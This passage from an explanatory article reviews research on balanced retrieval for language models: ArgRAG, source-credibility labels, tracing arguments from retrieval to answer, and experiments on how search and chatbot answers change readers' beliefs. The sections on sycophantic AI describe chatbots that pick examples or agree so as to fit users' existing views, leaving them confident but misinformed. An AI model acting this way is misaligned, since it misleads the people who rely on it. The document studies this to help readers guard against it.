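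With ten retrieved passages and GPT-4.1-mini, ArgRAG correctly judged 89.8% of the claims in PubHealth, a set of public health claims, compared with 67.0% for ordinary RAG and 83.8% for the same model without documents. On the RAGuard political claims, ArgRAG scored 80.4%, ordinary RAG 71.6% and the model without documents 72.5%. ArgRAG's advantage over using no documents was much smaller in some settings, such as 1.2 percentage points for GPT-3.5 on PubHealth. Some of the gain over ordinary RAG may come from removing irrelevant passages. When no passages are left, ArgRAG answers without documents, which worked better than ordinary RAG in most of these tests.

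The graph also lets a person challenge the result. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user who distrusts a supporting study and trusts the opposing one sets their base scores to 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The claim's strength then drops to 0.46, and the system rejects the claim. A model's written explanation doesn't give users this control, and it may not describe what produced the answer.

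But the formula counts repeated evidence as new evidence. With one supporting passage and one attacking passage, the claim's strength stays at 0.5. Adding a reprint of the supporting passage raises it to about 0.71, the same as a second independent study would. The system therefore has to merge copies before it builds the graph. The method also works much better for a claim such as "a ban cleans the air" than for "the city should ban cars", because the second claim requires weighing cleaner air against lost trade, and a single strength score can't show how much weight to give each.

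### Telling the model about its sources

Adding source information to each passage takes fewer resources than a debate or a graph. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with CONFACT, a dataset of claims for which a web search returns conflicting pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over remarks by the country's president. The Iranian agency Mehr News reported this, and the BBC published Pogba's denial.

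The researchers used descriptions of news organisations from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check at three stages. The table shows how often three models were right when asked for a direct answer on the 287 claims for which human annotators confirmed the conflict.

| Use of source information | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| Remove pages from unreliable sources | 69.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
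| Add a credibility score when ranking passages | 67.3% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Attach the description to each passage for the model to read | 72.8% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Attaching the description gave the best result for all three models, but the gain was two to eight extra claims out of 287. Adding credibility to the ranking made results worse, and Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible sources don't always have the most relevant evidence. They also warn that filtering can remove the counter-evidence a model needs to recognise a false claim.

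CONFACT also shows that a method can look accurate without resolving conflicts in the evidence. When the models judged each passage separately and took a majority vote, they scored about 83%, higher than any other method in the table. But 82% of the claims were false, so always answering "no" would have scored almost as well. The majority vote's F1 score, which gives true and false claims equal weight, was only 49 out of 100, compared with 64 to 68 for direct answers without source information.

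For the car ban, a useful note could be "city council, monitors at eight sites, 2025" or "traders' association, survey of its own members". This helps the model judge a factual claim and shows the reader who is speaking. A general trust score is less suitable for a dispute over values, because expertise can't settle it.

### Following each point from the pool to the answer

A position can be missing from an answer for many reasons, so a developer needs to find where it dropped out before choosing a remedy. Suppose people who know the car-ban dispute list seven points before the search. The system, which has room for five passages, then selects two that support the ban, two that oppose it and one that is neutral. The table traces each point through this invented run.

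| Point | Passages in the pool | Passages in the evidence set | In the answer | Where it dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: cleaner air | 8 | 1 | Two sentences | – |
| For: safer streets | 4 | 1 | One sentence | – |
| Neutral: usual exemptions | 3 | 1 | One sentence | – |
| Against: shops lose trade | 2 | 1 | "Some shopkeepers object" | Writing, in part |
| Against: disabled people depend on cars | 2 | 1 | Nothing | Writing |
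| Against: traffic moves to the next district | 1 | 0 | Nothing | Selection |
| Against: market traders unload at dawn | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Search or corpus |

The evidence set was balanced, but the answer wasn't. Of the four opposing points, three reached the pool, two of those reached the evidence set, and one of those reached the answer:

3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4

Both supporting points remained after every stage, so their result is 1. If the model adds a point from its training that isn't in any passage, the developer should count it separately.

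*Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) calls the last of these fractions the transfer rate, which is the share of the facts in the evidence set that reach the answer. For the opposing points here, it is 1/2 if a vague mention counts and 0 if the answer has to say what the shops could lose. Both figures are worth recording.

The trace can also keep developers from working on the wrong stage. Tu and colleagues used an answer key to choose ten documents that covered 86% of the expected facts, compared with 77% for their ordinary method, but the answers written from the better set contained no more of those facts. When the model instead reviewed its first answer, named the documents it had underused, and rewrote the answer from the same evidence, the share of essential facts it fully stated rose by 8.6 percentage points. Asking for a longer first answer didn't help. The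 test used a small model and questions that weren't chosen for being contested, so a developer would need to check that this second pass helps both sides.

To find out why the model left out the passage about disabled people, the developer can change one thing at a time, such as the order of the passages or the wording of the question, and run each version several times. If the point appears only when its passage is next to the question, the order is probably the cause. Asking the model is less reliable. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, its answer was correct for only 26% of 200 questions. Removing each passage in turn and comparing the answers measures each passage's effect directly.

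The model never saw the passage about traffic, so that point needs a different test. The developer can add the passage to the evidence set by hand. If the answer then mentions the traffic, a better selection method should solve the problem. If it doesn't, the developer also has to fix the writing stage.

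## What broader evidence does to readers' beliefs

Even when an answer covers every position, the reader still has to take it in and draw a sensible conclusion. A resident could read a balanced answer about car bans and be no better informed if they skimmed the half they disliked or believed an opposing passage that was wrong.

Researchers measure the effect on readers in three main ways, and an answer can succeed by one measure and fail by another.

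| Outcome | What a researcher might ask the resident | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one's mind | How strongly do you support a ban, before and after reading? | Whether the new view is better founded than the old one |
| Knowing the range of positions | What are the main arguments on each side? | Whether the resident can tell which arguments have good evidence |
| Being more accurate | How much have bans cut pollution elsewhere? | Whether a ban is worth its costs, which has no single correct answer |

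### Searching for what one already believes

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and what they would type into Google to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The terms tended to lean towards the person's existing belief, though only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24).

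The correlation was 0.34 among 713 people who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had searched to confirm what they believed, so most people probably didn't slant their searches on purpose.

To find out whether slanted searches affect beliefs, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their searches. The gap between the groups' averages ranged from 0.29 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a check, 251 people saw the same mixed results on caffeine under one of three search terms, and their beliefs didn't differ by search term. The search results had therefore caused the gap, not the wording of the search.

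Answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, produced gaps of about 0.5 in readers' beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. A token sentence such as "Some shopkeepers object" may therefore do little to balance a one-sided answer. What people searched for also affected their behaviour. In a laboratory, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Afterwards, 52% of those who searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

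### Warning users or changing the results

Leung and Urminsky first tried to get users to correct the problem themselves. A second search didn't help; among 130 people, final beliefs followed starting beliefs at least as closely after two searches as after one. A warning before the search worked better. In a study of 431 people assigned to search for caffeine's benefits or risks, the researchers first asked some of them how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite search term. This roughly halved the gap in beliefs between the two groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

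They then built a search engine and a chatbot that broadened the results without telling users. In the first test, 333 people typed their own searches about caffeine. People who saw results about both risks and benefits ended up with beliefs between those of people who saw only risks and people who saw only benefits. The table shows three further tests, in which a higher score means a more positive view of caffeine or of how thinking abilities change with age. The values of d are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

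| Topic and tool | People | Narrower version | Broader version | Average belief, narrower | Average belief, broader | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing, search engine | 770 | Results for the person's own search | Results for positive and negative views | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | Results for the person's own search | The same, alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.3 |
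| Ageing, chatbot | 793 | Instruction to give the most relevant and accurate answer | Instruction to give a balanced answer with pros and cons | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

Both chatbots had a limit of about 250 words, so the broader one didn't have its effect by giving people much more to read.

In all four tests, people rated the broader results about as useful and relevant as the narrower ones. The two larger tests in the table would probably have detected a drop of 0.2 standard deviations but could have missed a smaller one. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% said they were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. These results weaken the objection that users want only what they asked for, at least on subjects that don't divide people strongly. Leung and Urminsky warn that the benefit may not extend to topics on which people resist changing their views.

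### Why a changed mind is weak evidence

Leung and Urminsky found that the broader versions gave people a more positive view of ageing and thinking, but they didn't compare either group's view with the scientific evidence.

Readers' beliefs can move by the same amount whether they become more or less accurate. Suppose one resident thinks a car ban would cut pollution by 20%, another thinks 5%, and the best review of the evidence puts the figure at 15%. Their average error is 7.5 percentage points. If a sound answer brings both to 12%, their beliefs move by 7.5 points on average and their average error falls to 3. If an answer based on a poor study brings both to 6%, their beliefs move by the same average amount, but their average error rises to 9. Both answers also end the residents' disagreement, so reduced polarisation is no better a measure of success.

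One-sided information can change beliefs just as easily. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Compared with a page without an AI summary, a summary stressing benefits moved attitudes 0.25 standard deviations in one direction, and one stressing harms moved them 0.27 in the other. If there is a right answer, at most one of these summaries can have moved the average attitude closer to it. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar experiment on ranked-choice voting, where the slant of the information strongly affected people's views and a flattering tone affected them less.

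People can become more confident without becoming better informed. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of Wason's number puzzle. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even, and a chatbot supplied new examples after each guess. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 behaving as usual, people became more confident, but only 5.9% found the rule. When the chatbot gave random examples that fitted the rule, regardless of the guess, 29.5% found it. When it gave examples chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1% found it.

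Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would be misled by examples selected to fit their guess, if they thought the selection was unbiased. Suppose someone thinks a rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers", and that one in ten random sets of even numbers rises by two. Each example such as 8, 10, 12 seems to favour the first rule by ten to one, so after two examples the person is 99% sure of it. But a chatbot that always picks examples to fit the person's guess would have shown them under either rule, so the examples should not have changed the odds. People who word their searches to match what they already believe face the same risk if they assume the results are a fair sample.

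### Learning the arguments without changing sides

People can learn about a dispute and keep their original view. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to research a topic, such as school uniforms or a ban on bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Search users added 2.6 arguments on average and chatbot users added 2.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also scored almost the same for the reasoning behind their opinions.

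About two-thirds of each group reported exactly the same attitude as before, so measuring only attitudes might have suggested that most participants gained nothing. Participants may have already known some of the "new" arguments but not written them down the first time. The experiment also compared two tools that both gave fairly comprehensive information, so it doesn't show what balanced evidence adds.

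Earlier research on search engines mostly measured attitudes. *This Is Not What We Ordered*, by Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, tested why rankings that favour one viewpoint might sway people. According to Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, it found no difference in attitude change between the ranking conditions. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), users who saw labels showing which side each result took clicked on a more diverse set of results, but the labels had no convincing effect on their attitudes. Neither result rules out that people learned more about the other side.

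Wang and Liu had 1,321 people carry out three consecutive searches on one topic and report their attitude after each. Most of the change came after the first search, which suggests that a system should give balanced evidence in its first answer instead of waiting for a follow-up question. But some of that early change may be a statistical effect, because the researchers admitted only people who already had an opinion, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again.

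### When users steer the conversation

A chatbot's users choose each new question, so they can avoid opposing views even when the documents it searches are balanced. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested this with 115 people and topics such as universal health care in the United States. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Both tools searched the same 47 documents on each topic, 18 supporting, 20 opposing and nine neutral.

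For each person, the study measured the percentage of queries that agreed with their existing view minus the percentage that went against it. This difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for the search page and 15.0 for the chatbot. Adding links to sources didn't reduce the difference (16.2). Attitudes barely changed in any group, and the essays people wrote afterwards were equally one-sided across groups. But chatbot users who later read one article from each side preferred the one they already agreed with by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search users.

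In a second experiment, with 223 people, the chatbot agreed with the user, stayed neutral or disagreed. The difference in queries rose to 42.9 points when it agreed, compared with 15.6 when it was neutral and 12.3 when it disagreed. Users didn't rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, so developers can't rely on them to notice this slant. The disagreeing chatbot made essays somewhat more balanced but had little effect on queries or attitudes.

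More recent results on opposing arguments are more encouraging. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against people's most polarised political views. Across two experiments with 1,035 participants, those views became less polarised. These chatbots debated users directly, whereas the 2024 chatbot answered search queries, which may explain the different result. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), which covers search results and AI-generated podcasts, reports that attitudes changed less when people encountered opposing views, and less on highly controversial topics than on moderately controversial ones.

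### Measuring whether readers are better informed

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, provides the clearest evidence on accuracy. Researchers asked 2,858 people in the UK how strongly they believed true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Participants then researched two of the four issues with a chatbot or a search engine. Afterwards, they believed the true claims more and the false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

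The trial shows that people can become more accurate after using a chatbot, but AISI didn't compare broad answers with narrow ones. Leung and Urminsky made that comparison but didn't test accuracy. Together, the results make it plausible that broader evidence improves accuracy, but they don't establish it.

Accuracy can't settle whether a policy is worthwhile, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard for such questions. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, and researchers record their opinions before and after. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. Most discussed policies that earlier polls had covered, while a control group discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended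 to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had.

However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that a model may change opinions differently from deliberation even when the results look similar. And the standard is only as good as the polls' briefing material, which someone had to select and balance.

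### When broader results include worse ones

Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results can expose people to inaccurate content. If a topic attracts a lot of misinformation, people whose own searches would have found mostly sound pages may see more false ones, while people who search for a conspiracy theory may see fewer. These effects could offset each other in the average. Leung and Urminsky add that broader results may only confuse people who want a specific fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

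In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that offered four mainstream headlines on climate change and four alternative ones, some of which called it a hoax. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than other participants did. In the larger of two studies, with 177 people, they also spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones. Dubey told Dolan that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could also legitimise misinformation. Users may therefore like a balanced answer and find it useful even when half its evidence is bad.

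On settled questions, a trial should therefore also ask readers how much they think experts agree, because a balanced AI answer could mislead them about this, as the paired comments misled Koehler's participants.

### A trial with readers

A developer could randomly assign each reader an answer based on either the ordinary top five passages or a balanced set. The same model would write both answers, at a similar length. Before and after reading, each person would state their view, list the main arguments on each side and estimate a few figures that good reviews have established. Repeating the questions some weeks later would show whether they remembered what they had learned.

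On factual questions, the main result should be how much the error in readers' beliefs changes. On questions of value, it should be how many of the main positions readers can describe in terms that supporters of those positions would accept. The developer should still record changes of mind, because a large shift in one direction on an open question may be a sign of remaining slant.

The trial needs enough people to detect a realistic effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level:

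people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.4, similar to Leung and Urminsky's results on ageing, requires about 100 people per group. Gains in accuracy may well be smaller than shifts in belief, and detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 400 per group. A developer who also wants to know whether the method harms readers on settled questions needs that many people for those questions alone.
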